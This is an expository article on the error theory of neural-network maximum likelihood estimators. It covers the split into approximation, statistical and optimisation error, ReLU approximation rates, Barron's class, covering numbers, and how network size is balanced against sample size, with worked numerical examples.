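# Error rates of neural-network maximum likelihood estimators, and the gap between global optima and gradient training

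## Likelihood, neural networks and the three sources of error

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Maximum likelihood is a general method for choosing parameters by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. Most networks that predict a quantity, label an image or continue a text are trained with some form of this criterion. The fitted network is then an estimate of an unknown truth, and statisticians study how large its error is and how fast that error falls as the sample grows.

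A fitted network can differ from the truth for three reasons. Approximation error arises when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the truth exactly. Statistical error arises because the sample is finite, so the network that fits it best is generally not the one that would fit unlimited data best. Optimisation error arises when training stops before reaching the best fit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of all three. Most theorems about error rates bound the first two and set the third to zero, but networks in practice are trained by gradient descent, which is not generally guaranteed to reach the best fit.

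### Networks and their size

The theory mostly concerns feedforward networks with rectified linear units (ReLU). The input x is a vector of d numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise; in symbols it applies σ(z) = max(z, 0). Units in the next layer do the same to the outputs of the first, and so on, until a last unit takes a plain weighted sum plus a constant. With two hidden layers the whole function is

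f(x) = A₂ σ(A₁ σ(A₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂,

where the matrices A hold the weights, the vectors b hold the constants, and σ acts on each entry separately. The result is piecewise linear in x.

The depth L is the number of hidden layers and the width H is the number of units in each. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, count the parameters of such a network as

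N = (d + 1)H + (L − 1)(H² + H) + H + 1.

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 parameters. Conventions for depth differ, and Jiao and colleagues count the weight matrices, which gives this network depth three. Real networks are much larger and often have more parameters than training samples. *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) cites the image classifier AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. The total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how flexible the fit is, and Schmidt-Hieber's theory counts only the non-zero ones.

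A neural network with fixed width and depth defines a class of functions as its parameters vary. A sieve is such a class whose permitted size grows with the sample size n.

### Likelihood as a loss

Each network f in the class defines a probability, or probability density, p_f for every possible observation. Given n independent observations Z₁, …, Zₙ, the average log-likelihood of f is (1/n) Σ log p_f(Zᵢ), and the global maximiser is the network in the class with the highest average. Software conventionally minimises, so practitioners negate the average log-likelihood and call the result a loss.

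For a numerical response Y equal to f(x) plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance v, two lines turn likelihood into least squares:

log p_f(y | x) = −(y − f(x))² / (2v) − ½ log(2πv)

average log-likelihood = −(1/2v) · (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² + constant.

The constant does not depend on f, so the network with the highest likelihood has the smallest mean squared error on the sample.

For class labels the network has one output per class, and a final step (softmax) exponentiates the outputs and divides by their sum, which makes them probabilities p₁(x), …, p_K(x). Let y_k be 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Then

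log p_f(y | x) = Σ_k y_k log p_k(x)

−(average log-likelihood) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(probability the network gave to the label of example i).

The second line is the cross-entropy loss. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe this approach as maximum likelihood for a categorical variable, "the bog standard way of estimating parameters". Jiao and colleagues write language-model pretraining in the same form, with each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary as a class and the preceding text as the input.

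Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021) point out in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* that if the function class contains only constant functions, the global maximiser is the vector of observed class frequencies. At the other extreme, if the function class is rich enough to give probability one to every observed label, the loss falls to zero and the network interpolates the data.

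### Measuring the distance from the truth

The population risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh observation, and the excess risk is R(f) − R(f₀), where f₀ is the truth. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the excess risk is the expected value of log(p₀/p_f) under the true distribution p₀, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p_f from p₀. For regression, one can also measure risk by squared error. Because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on X, the cross term drops out and the excess risk is exactly the average of (f(X) − f₀(X))². Under Gaussian noise with variance v, the KL divergence is this average divided by 2v.

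A second measure is the squared Hellinger distance, h² = ∫(√p₀ − √p_f)², which lies between 0 and 2. Kaji (2026) notes in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* that some authors put a factor of ½ in front, which halves every value.

Take a coin with true probability of heads 0.5 and an estimate of 0.6. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020

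h² = (√0.5 − √0.6)² + (√0.5 − √0.4)² ≈ 0.0046 + 0.0056 ≈ 0.010.

KL is typically about twice h² when the two distributions are close together, and h² never exceeds KL. Kaji proves this bound by applying the inequality (√x − 1)² ≤ x − 1 − log x to the ratio x = p/p₀ and averaging both sides under the true distribution p₀.

The reverse does not hold. If the estimate for the fair coin is 1 instead of 0.6, it gives tails probability zero although tails can occur, so KL is infinite while h² is only 0.59. The maximum likelihood estimate for a coin is the observed frequency, and n tosses all land the same way with probability 2/2ⁿ, so the expected KL divergence is infinite for every n. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber prove a similar result for functions: if the true probability is one half everywhere and the class contains a function that equals 0 on one part of the input space and 1 on another, some maximum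 likelihood estimate has infinite expected KL. Likelihood theorems therefore often bound the Hellinger distance, or a version of KL that caps the logarithm.

This problem does not arise when the class probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Farrell and colleagues assume that the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of the squared error, so a bound on either one also bounds the other, up to a constant factor. They verify this condition for least squares and for logistic regression (the two-class case of cross-entropy).

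### Smoothness and rates

No estimator can do well if the true function is completely arbitrary, so theorems restrict it, usually by assuming that it is smooth. Let s be the largest integer strictly below β. A function is β-smooth, or Hölder with index β, if its partial derivatives up to order s exist and are bounded, and those of order s change by at most a constant times |x − y|^(β − s) between points x and y. For β = 1, this means the function has a bounded slope but may have corners. For β = 2, the slope must also change at a bounded rate.

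An error has rate n^(−a) if it stays below some constant times n^(−a) as n grows. The constant can be very large and can depend on the number of input variables d, and authors often ignore logarithmic factors. For β-smooth regression functions, the minimax rate for squared error, which is the best worst-case rate any estimator can achieve, is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With β = 2 and one input, this rate is n^(−4/5), and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. But with β = 2 and a hundred inputs, it is n^(−1/26), and halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data.

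### Gradient descent

To look for the global maximiser, practitioners start from random parameters θ and repeatedly move them a small step in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest:

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the training loss at θ),

with a step size η. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example, or from a few, which makes each step far cheaper and noisier.

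If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, small enough gradient steps lead to the minimum. Bottou and Bousquet assume convexity in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, where they treat optimisation accuracy as something that improves with computing time. They distinguish small-scale problems, where the data are the limit and one may as well optimise fully, from large-scale problems, where computing time is the limit. In large-scale problems, a crude optimiser that processes more examples can give better predictions than an exact one that processes fewer. A neural network's loss is not convex in the parameters, so the iteration can stall at a local minimum or a saddle point, and more computing time does not necessarily improve optimisation accuracy.

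### The decomposition

Write S(f) for the loss of f averaged over the sample and R(f) for the population risk. Let t be the trained network, m the global maximiser (which has the smallest S in the class), and g any fixed network in the class. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives an identity:

R(t) − R(f₀) = [R(t) − S(t)] + [S(t) − S(m)] + [S(m) − S(g)] + [S(g) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f₀)].

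Let G be the largest value of |R(f) − S(f)| over all networks f in the class. Then:

1. The first bracket is at most G, because t belongs to the class.
2. The second is the optimisation error, by definition.
3. The third is zero or negative, because no network in the class has a smaller S than m.
4. The fourth is at most G, because g belongs to the class.
5. The fifth is the excess risk of g. Choosing g as the best network in the class makes it the approximation error.

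Hence

excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2G + optimisation error.

If no network attains the smallest value, the same argument works with infima in place of m and g. The proof has to bound the gap over the whole class, not just at t, because t depends on the sample, and a network fits the observations it was trained on better than it fits new ones. Since g does not depend on the sample, the fourth bracket averages to zero over repeated samples. Jiao and colleagues use this in regression to replace 2G with G in expectation.

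A coin-tossing example illustrates the three sources of error. Suppose the coin is fair but the model allows only probabilities of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, so the best member of the class is g = 0.6. Ten tosses give seven heads, so the global maximiser is 0.7. The optimiser starts at 0.9 and stops early, at 0.75.

| Bracket | Value |
|---|---|
| R(t) − S(t), flattery by the sample | 0.2197 |
| S(t) − S(m), optimisation error | 0.0064 |
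| S(m) − S(g) | −0.0216 |
| S(g) − R(g) | −0.0811 |
| R(g) − R(f₀), approximation error | 0.0204 |
| Excess risk | 0.1438 |

The gap between sample and population is widest at a probability of 0.9, where it is 0.439, so the bound is about 0.91, six times the true figure. Most of the slack comes from this probability, which is far from both the optimiser's final answer and the global maximiser. For classes that are linear in k parameters, Bottou and Bousquet quote a bound on the expected gap of order √(k/n), and they call the resulting rate pessimistic in many important cases. Faster rates need a sharper decomposition that keeps a negative multiple of the excess risk inside the statistical term.

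The same three terms appear when error is measured by Hellinger distance. In *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, Tian and Shen (2026) define their estimator as any member of the sieve whose average log-likelihood is within a tolerance ε of the highest. They bound its expected squared Hellinger distance from the truth by a constant times the sum of an approximation term, a term for the complexity of the sieve, and ε. Unlike least squares, their bound also requires the network that approximates the truth to be close to it in a stricter, likelihood-based sense. This is probably because a model can be at a moderate Hellinger distance from the truth and still give zero probability to data that occur, as in the example of the coin with estimate 1.

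### The term that theorems set to zero

The third term is a shortfall on the training sample, and it can raise or lower the error on new data. If the optimiser in the coin example had started from 0.6 and stopped at 0.65, its training shortfall would have been about the same (0.0056), but its excess risk would have been 0.047, lower than the global maximiser's 0.087. Something similar happens with real networks. In *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025) split the risk into exact differences instead of upper bounds. They remark that the term for the training algorithm is typically negative, because early stopping and other regularisation help on new data. They then leave that term out of their analysis.

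Most of the literature also leaves out optimisation error. In the review by Jiao and colleagues, both the classical analyses and those that control the size of the weights assume an exact minimiser of the training loss but give no method for computing it. The other results it covers analyse a specified algorithm and compare its output with an explicitly constructed network instead of the global likelihood maximiser.

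Schmidt-Hieber keeps the shortfall as an explicit quantity and proves that, in a suitably chosen sparse class, a method attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors if and only if it almost minimises the training loss. This does not really conflict with the remark of Rödder and colleagues, which concerns a minimiser that overfits. Schmidt-Hieber chooses the class so that its minimiser does not overfit, and a large shortfall can then only make the estimator worse. He left open how fast the shortfall shrinks with n for stochastic gradient descent, and only sketched a possible proof.

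## How network size limits approximation accuracy

One network close to the true function f₀ is enough to bound the approximation error from above. If a network differs from f₀ by at most ε at every input, its excess squared error in regression is at most ε². The bound therefore depends on how small ε can be with N parameters, in the worst case over all β-smooth functions on the cube [0,1]^d whose values and derivatives are bounded by a fixed constant.

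A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it needs many pieces to follow a curve closely, and a deep network can produce them with relatively few parameters. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used this to approximate any smooth function by combining approximations of the squaring function.

### From a sawtooth to a square

Let T(x) be the "tooth" that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units compute it:

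T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) + 2σ(x − 1).

Each further application of T doubles the number of teeth, so T_k, the result of applying T k times, is a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth of height 1.

Now join points on the curve x² by straight lines, at spacing 2^(−k), and call the result S_k. A chord of x² over an interval of length h lies above the curve by h²/4 at the midpoint. Halving the spacing removes exactly this gap at each midpoint, so S_(k−1) − S_k is a sawtooth with teeth of height 4^(−k). Starting from S₀(x) = x,

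S_k(x) = x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_k(x)/4^k,

and the remaining error is at most 4^(−(k+1)). At x = 0.3, where the true square is 0.09, the sum runs as follows.

| k | T_k(0.3) | S_k(0.3) | Error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

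Each further term requires one more layer of at most five units, with three for the tooth, one to carry x forward and one for the running sum. Ten layers reduce the error to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The corresponding S₁₀ has 1,024 linear pieces, and a network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand units to represent it. Yarotsky also proves that, at any fixed depth, the number of units needed to approximate every nonlinear twice-differentiable function must grow as a power of 1/ε. With unrestricted depth, approximating x² takes only about log(1/ε) units.

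### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). For numbers of size up to R, the network first divides by 2R so that the values to be squared lie in [0,1], then multiplies the combined squares by 2R². An error of δ in each square becomes an error of at most 6R²δ in the product. If either factor is zero, the approximate squares cancel and the output is exactly zero.

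Repeated products give polynomials, and near any point a smooth function is close to its Taylor polynomial. Yarotsky covers the cube with a grid of (q + 1)^d points spaced 1/q apart and takes the Taylor polynomial of degree β − 1 at each point (for whole-number β). He multiplies each polynomial by a bump function that equals 1 near its own grid point and falls to 0 before the next, then adds the results. The bumps add up to 1 everywhere, and at most 2^d of them are non-zero at any input. The sum is therefore a weighted average of nearby Taylor polynomials, and its error is at most a constant times q^(−β).

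Each bump is a product of d piecewise-linear functions, one per input variable. The approximation is therefore a sum of at most d^β(q + 1)^d terms, each a coefficient times a product of at most d + β − 1 simple factors. A small subnetwork with about log(1/ε) parameters approximates each product. Each subnetwork outputs exactly zero away from its own grid point, so at any input only the errors from the 2^d neighbouring grid points add up, however fine the grid.

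The parameter count follows. An error of ε requires q of order ε^(−1/β), hence

N ≈ q^d · log(1/ε) ≈ ε^(−d/β) · log(1/ε), or ε ≈ N^(−β/d) up to logarithms.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, removed the logarithm by letting all grid points share one subnetwork for the polynomial arithmetic.

The approximation error of a network with N parameters falls as N^(−β/d), so the squared error falls as N^(−2β/d). With β = 2, halving the error takes four times as many parameters when d = 4 and about a million (2²⁰) times as many when d = 40. A larger N also raises the statistical error, so the best network size depends on the sample size.

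### Faster rates from very deep networks

A 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli implies that N^(−β/d) is the best possible rate for any model whose parameters vary continuously with the target function. Yarotsky's construction meets this condition because only the Taylor coefficients depend on the target.

If the weights need not depend continuously on the target, the lower bound on the error is smaller. Divide the cube into cells of side proportional to ε^(1/β), and consider targets that have a bump of height 2ε in every cell, pointing either up or down. There are about ε^(−d/β) cells, and a network within ε of such a target matches the sign of the bump at the centre of each one. An architecture that can approximate all these targets can therefore produce every pattern of signs on ε^(−d/β) points. The largest number of points on which an architecture can do this is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis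 (VC) dimension, which for ReLU networks is at most a constant times N². Hence ε cannot fall faster than N^(−2β/d). For a network with L layers the VC dimension is at most of order N·L·log N, so if depth grows only logarithmically, ε cannot fall faster than N^(−β/d), up to logarithms.

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, reached the higher accuracy limit for functions with bounded slope (β = 1). His network first interpolates the target on a coarse grid, then corrects the result on a much finer grid inside each coarse cell. From one fine point to the next, the remaining error, rounded to a multiple of a fixed unit, changes by −1, 0 or +1 units. Writing these changes as the digits 0, 1 and 2 turns the correction for a whole cell into one base-3 number, which the network stores as a single weight. For example, the changes 0, +1, −1,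 +1 become 0.1202. To decode the number, the network repeatedly multiplies by 3, reads off the integer part and subtracts it, using a few layers per digit.

Because all cells share one decoder with about N parameters, about N other weights can each store about N digits. Together these digits describe the function at about N² fine grid points spaced N^(−2/d) apart, and the error is of the same order as the spacing. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the result to every smoothness β by storing Taylor coefficients in the same way. A plain fully connected network of width 2d + 10 then attains the rate N^(−2β/d), up to a logarithmic factor. For β = 2 and d = 4, halving the error now takes twice as many parameters instead of four times as many.

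A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it extracts the integer part of a number with a steep ramp. For one of these weights with 100 base-3 digits, the slope of that ramp must exceed 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷, but the largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A single-precision weight also holds only about 15 base-3 digits. Because of the rounding, a tiny change in the target can flip a digit and change the weight abruptly. Yarotsky noted in 2018 that his networks resemble the very deep residual networks used for image recognition, but only the architecture is similar, not the weights. He and Zhevnerchuk later wrote that the discontinuous dependence of the weights on the target should make such networks hard to train by the usual gradient methods.

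For estimation, the fast rate is largely an artifact of counting weights rather than bits. Any family of networks that reaches accuracy ε on all β-smooth functions must hold at least about ε^(−d/β) bits of information about the target. A network at the slower rate uses about ε^(−d/β) weights of ordinary precision, while a very deep one uses about ε^(−d/(2β)) weights of about ε^(−d/(2β)) bits each. The bits must come from the sample in either case, so having fewer weights does not reduce the data needed. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk show that if units may also compute a sine, a single weight can encode the entire target, and the error falls as exp(−c√N) for some constant c. They regard this more extreme result as purely theoretical. Parameter count measures the complexity of a class only if something also limits the size and precision of the weights.

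### Width, depth and constants

Later results express the error in terms of both width H and depth L, as (H·L)^(−2β/d) up to logarithms. Jiao and colleagues trace these results through several papers. A fully connected network has about N = H²L parameters, so this formula gives both rates above. The error is N^(−β/d) if depth is fixed and H grows as √N, and N^(−2β/d) if width is fixed and L grows as N.

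The version of the theorem that Jiao and colleagues use has an error prefactor that is polynomial in d, where earlier ones were exponential, but the width still contains a factor 3^d. With d = 10 and β = 2, the narrowest network the theorem allows is about 2.7 billion units wide. The error bound is 7,600·B·(J·I)^(−0.4), where B bounds the target and its slopes, and the whole numbers J and I set the width and depth. The constant function zero already has error at most B, so the bound improves on it only when J·I exceeds five billion. Theorems of this kind describe how error scales but do not predict the accuracy of a network of practical size.

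### Barron's class

The dependence on d disappears from the exponent under a different assumption about the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions that are combinations of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω, and measured how strongly they oscillate by

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

Barron proved that a network with one hidden layer of H units can approximate f on a ball of radius r with average squared error at most (2rC_f)²/H, for any distribution of inputs on the ball. His units are sigmoidal, which means their output goes from 0 to 1 as the input grows. If σ is the ReLU function, the difference σ(z) − σ(z − 1) is such a unit, so the result also holds for ReLU networks with twice as many units.

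The proof is a sampling argument. Each Fourier wave varies in only one direction, so it can be written as a sum of steps along that direction, and each step is the limit of increasingly steep sigmoidal units. Apart from the constant f(0), the target is therefore an average of infinitely many single units, each of height at most 2rC_f. If H of these units are drawn independently at random and averaged, the expected squared error is 1/H times the variance of a single draw. At least one set of H units must have an error no larger than this expectation.

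By contrast, a weighted sum of H basis functions chosen in advance, such as polynomials or splines, has a worst-case squared error over this class of at least order H^(−2/d). With d = 100, halving the squared error would take about 10¹⁵ times as many fixed functions, but only twice as many adjustable units.

Barron's bound depends on C_f, which is finite if f has continuous partial derivatives of order about d/2 + 2, or order 52 for a hundred inputs. The classical rate under smoothness β = d/2 is also N^(−1) for squared error, so part of the gain comes from a class of functions that becomes more restrictive as d grows. C_f can also be finite but very large. Barron warns that it is often exponentially large in d, and then H must be exponentially large too. It is much smaller for some functions, such as the bell-shaped exp(−|x|²/2), for which C_f is at most √d. With a hundred inputs and r =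 1, the bound for this function is 400/H, so 40,000 units bring the squared error to 0.01. Functions that depend on the input through a single weighted sum can have a C_f that does not depend on d. Barron's assumption is useful where there is reason to expect such structure, but ordinary smoothness does not guarantee a small C_f.

His networks also need much smaller weights than the very deep ones. With logistic units, the weights inside the units need to grow only about as fast as √H·log H to preserve the rate.

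### Limits on the size of the weights

Statistical bounds can limit the size of the weights instead of their number, which is useful when a network has more parameters than there are samples. This limit reduces approximation accuracy. The ReLU network σ(x) + σ(−x), with two output weights of 1, equals |x|. It has norm 2 under a common measure that multiplies the sizes of successive weight matrices, and no ReLU network with a smaller norm represents |x| exactly. For smooth functions, *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) gives a lower bound on the error that depends on the norm limit but not on the width, so beyond some point extra units do not help unless the weights may also grow. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) extends such bounds to many activation functions other than ReLU.

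For one hidden layer the trade-off has an explicit form. Let K be a limit on the path norm, the sum over all routes from an input to the output of the product of the absolute weights along the route. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (2026) quotes a result of Yang and Zhou from 2025 in which the error is of order

max{ H^(−β/d), K^(−2β/(d + 3 − 2β)) },

a formula that makes sense only for 2β < d + 3. With β = 2 and d = 4, the two terms are H^(−1/2) and K^(−4/3), so halving the error takes four times the width and about 1.7 times the norm. Whichever term is larger sets the accuracy. For deep networks, *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a rate that is a power of the norm limit alone and holds at every width above a threshold, including widths at which parameters far outnumber samples.

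### Existence without a search method

All these upper bounds establish that a good network exists, but not how to find it from data. Yarotsky sets the output weights to the target's Taylor coefficients, which requires knowing the target, and Barron's proof draws units from a distribution that depends on the target's Fourier transform. The global maximiser by definition fits the sample at least as well as the constructed network, but a network trained by gradient descent may fit it worse. A fast approximation rate in the network size N also does not imply a fast estimation rate in the sample size n. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove that there are classes that small networks approximate very well but no method can learn from samples at a comparable speed.

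Building on a lemma of Lee Jones, Barron showed that one can add units one at a time, leaving the earlier ones fixed apart from a common rescaling, and still obtain a squared error of order 1/H. Each step is a smaller problem than fitting all the units at once, but the error surface for a single unit still has many local minima. In 1993 he knew of no algorithm proven to find accurate estimates for his class in time polynomial in d.

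## How approximation and sampling error combine into a convergence rate

A larger network can approximate the true function more closely, but a sample of size n determines its parameters less precisely. For a β-smooth regression function of d variables, a network of moderate depth with N parameters has a squared approximation error of about N^(-2β/d) and a statistical error of about N/n. The best network size makes the two errors roughly equal.

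### What N parameters cost

The figure N/n comes from ordinary linear regression. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of N fixed functions, the true function has this form, and the noise has variance v. Least squares projects the n responses onto the model's N-dimensional space. This leaves the true function unchanged and keeps the noise in only N of n directions. Each direction carries variance v, so the squared errors at the n sample points add up to vN on average, and their mean is vN/n. With 1,000 parameters, a million observations and v = 1, this is 0.001.

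A network is not linear in its parameters, so the projection argument fails, but one can count functions instead. Suppose the class contains only M functions and the truth f₀ is one of them. The least-squares fit f̂ has a training loss no larger than that of f₀. Writing Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ and expanding the squares gives

(1/n) Σ (f̂(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ))² ≤ (2/n) Σ ξᵢ (f̂(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ)).

Let D² be the left side. For a single function at distance D from the truth, the right side is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2D√(v/n). The largest of M such variables is rarely much more than √(2 log M) standard deviations above zero. Hence D² is at most about 2D√(2v·log M/n), and dividing by D and squaring gives

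D² ≤ 8v·log M/n.

The price of choosing among M functions is therefore proportional to log M.

A finite set of networks can approximate an infinite class. The covering number C(ε) is the smallest number of networks in the class such that every other one lies within ε of one of them. If each of N parameters ranges over a bounded interval, a grid with about 1/ε values per parameter has (1/ε)^N points, so log C(ε) is about N·log(1/ε). Dividing by n gives N/n again, with an extra logarithm. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a bound of this kind for one hidden layer of r sigmoid units, with an exponent equal to the number of parameters, r(d + 2) + 1.

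Depth also increases log C(ε), because a small change to a weight in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each layer can amplify it. To compensate, the grid must be finer by a factor that grows exponentially with the depth L, so log C(ε) grows to about N·L up to logarithms. Schmidt-Hieber proves a sampling-error term of this form, which for s non-zero weights is a constant times (s + 1)·log(n(s + 1)^L·d)/n.

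Unlike counting grid points, using the pseudo-dimension doesn't require a limit on the size of the weights. The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued outputs by giving each input point its own threshold in place of zero, and for a fixed ReLU architecture the two are equal. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the upper bound of order N·L·log N is nearly tight, since some networks have a pseudo-dimension of at least a constant multiple of N·L·log(N/L). These networks store many digits in one weight, as Yarotsky's very deep networks do.

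Parameters near the input add more to the upper bound because their effects pass through more layers. Bartlett and colleagues account for this by replacing L with an average depth. The network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units has 9, 12 and 4 parameters in successive layers, 25 in total, so its average depth is (9 + 21 + 25)/25 = 2.2 instead of 3. Their explicit formula then bounds the network's VC dimension by about 530. The pseudo-dimension bounds the covering number on any n sample points, and log C(ε) is again about N·L up to logarithmic factors.

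*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) shows that, for a norm-bounded class of networks with width H and depth L, the best worst-case squared error of any method lies between multiples of L·H²/n and L²·H²·log(LHn)/n. Since N is about L·H², no method can achieve a worst-case error much below N/n over such a class, so the N/n term is not an artifact of these proofs. Whether the additional factor of L in the upper bound is necessary remains open.

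### Slow and fast rates

The basic decomposition bounds the excess risk by the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error and 2G, where G is the largest gap between population loss and sample loss over the class. An average of n bounded losses fluctuates by about 1/√n, and G is about √(log C/n), or √(N/n) for fixed depth. This is a weaker bound than N/n. With N = 1,000 and n = 10⁶, it is about 0.03 instead of 0.001.

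Much of G doesn't affect which network fits best, because it shifts the losses of all networks by the same amount. This shift is the difference between the average squared noise and v, and it affects even the sample loss of the truth f₀. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a million observations, it is typically about 0.0014, which alone exceeds 0.001.

The asymmetric decomposition removes this common shift. Let t be the trained network, and let S and R be the sample and population losses. Then

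R(t) − R(f₀) = [R(t) + R(f₀) − 2S(t)] + 2[S(t) − R(f₀)].

The loss S(t) exceeds the sample loss of any fixed comparison network g by at most the optimisation error, and S(g) averages R(g). So the second bracket is on average at most the approximation error plus the optimisation error. Replacing the first bracket by its largest value over the class gives the version that Jiao and colleagues use:

expected excess risk ≤ 2 × approximation error + 2 × optimisation error + E max over f of [R(f) + R(f₀) − 2S(f)].

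Since S(f₀) has mean R(f₀) and does not depend on f, we can rewrite the expression inside the maximum as twice the sampling error in the excess loss of f, minus the excess risk of f. The subtraction matters because a network far from the truth may have a large sampling error, but it also has a large excess risk.

The sampling error, moreover, shrinks as the network approaches the truth. On one observation the excess loss is

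(Y − f)² − (Y − f₀)² = (f₀ − f)(2Y − f − f₀).

If responses and network outputs all lie between −B and B, the second factor is at most 4B in size. The variance of the excess loss is then at most 16B²·r, where r is the excess risk of f. Over the class, the sampling error at excess risk r is about 4B√(2r·log C/n), and for every r

2 · 4B√(2r·log C/n) − r ≤ 32B²·log C/n,

because 2a√r − r is never more than a². The statistical term is therefore of order log C/n, without the square root.

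If log C = 1,000 and n = 10⁶, then, ignoring constants, a network with excess risk 0.04 has a sampling error of about 0.006, far too small for it to beat a good network by chance. At an excess risk of 0.001, the sampling error is also about 0.001, so the network could beat a better one by chance. Statisticians call restricting the analysis to functions near the truth localisation. To make the argument rigorous, Jiao and colleagues apply a concentration inequality at a sequence of excess risks, each double the last, and add up the small probabilities of failure. The argument requires a bounded loss, but a log-likelihood need not be bounded.

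### Balancing the two errors

With depth fixed or growing only logarithmically, the total squared error is about

N^(-2β/d) + N/n.

The two terms are equal when N^(1 + 2β/d) = n, which gives

N = n^(d/(2β+d)) and squared error ≈ n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

For β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, N is about 1,000 and each term is about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Parameters N | Approximation error | Statistical error | Sum |
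|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

With the slow statistical term √(N/n), the two terms would balance at N = 100, giving a squared error of about 0.01. The general slow rate is n^(-2β/(4β+d)).

Very deep networks reach the same rate. Their squared approximation error is N^(-4β/d), but their depth L is proportional to N, so the sampling error N·L/n becomes N²/n. In the example, both terms equal 0.001 at N ≈ 32. For functions with bounded slope, *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that very deep fully connected networks attain the optimal rate, and removes a factor of (log n)⁶, about seven million at n = 10⁶, from an earlier bound.

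Logarithmic factors also matter at practical sample sizes in other theorems. Schmidt-Hieber's bound, for networks with depth of order log n, is a constant times n^(-2β/(2β+d))·(log n)³, where log is the natural logarithm. At n = 10⁶, (log n)³ is about 2,600, so even with a constant of 1 the bound would be 2.6 instead of 0.001. Schmidt-Hieber thinks these factors are probably an artifact of the proof, but 0.001 is still an idealised figure.

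The best N also depends on β, which is usually unknown. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, an upper bound on the smoothness is enough to choose the depth, and the width can be large, but the number of non-zero weights must be of the right order. He suggests that adding a penalty proportional to this number might allow it to be chosen automatically, but leaves the question open.

### How small the optimisation error must be

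These rates assume that training reaches the global minimum of the loss. Schmidt-Hieber's bounds also cover training that falls short of it, with expected optimisation error Δ. Up to factors that can be taken close to 1, the squared error is at least Δ minus the statistical error, and at most the sum of Δ, the approximation error and the statistical error.

If Δ = 0.01 in the example, the squared error lies between roughly 0.009 and 0.012, about ten times the error achievable with this sample. With exact optimisation, 10,000 observations would have been enough for an error of 0.01, so the imperfect training wastes 99% of the data. The shortfall is also hard to notice because, with noise of variance 1, the training loss is close to 1 and 0.01 is only about 1% of it.

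To preserve the rate, the shortfall must shrink at least as fast as n^(-2β/(2β+d)), which is n^(-1/2) in this case. A fixed tolerance that is harmless at one sample size eventually dominates the error as the sample grows. Shen and colleagues, like Tian and Shen, define the estimator with a tolerance that must shrink to zero as n grows. These definitions do not show that a particular training algorithm meets the tolerance.

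### The curse of dimensionality

To cut the squared error tenfold, the sample must grow by a factor of 10^(1 + d/(2β)), and the best network size grows by a factor of 10^(d/(2β)). For β = 2, these factors are 10^(1 + d/4) and 10^(d/4).

| Inputs d | Rate | Factor for the sample | Factor for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(-2/3) | 32 | 3.2 |
| 4 | n^(-1/2) | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | n^(-2/7) | 3,160 | 316 |
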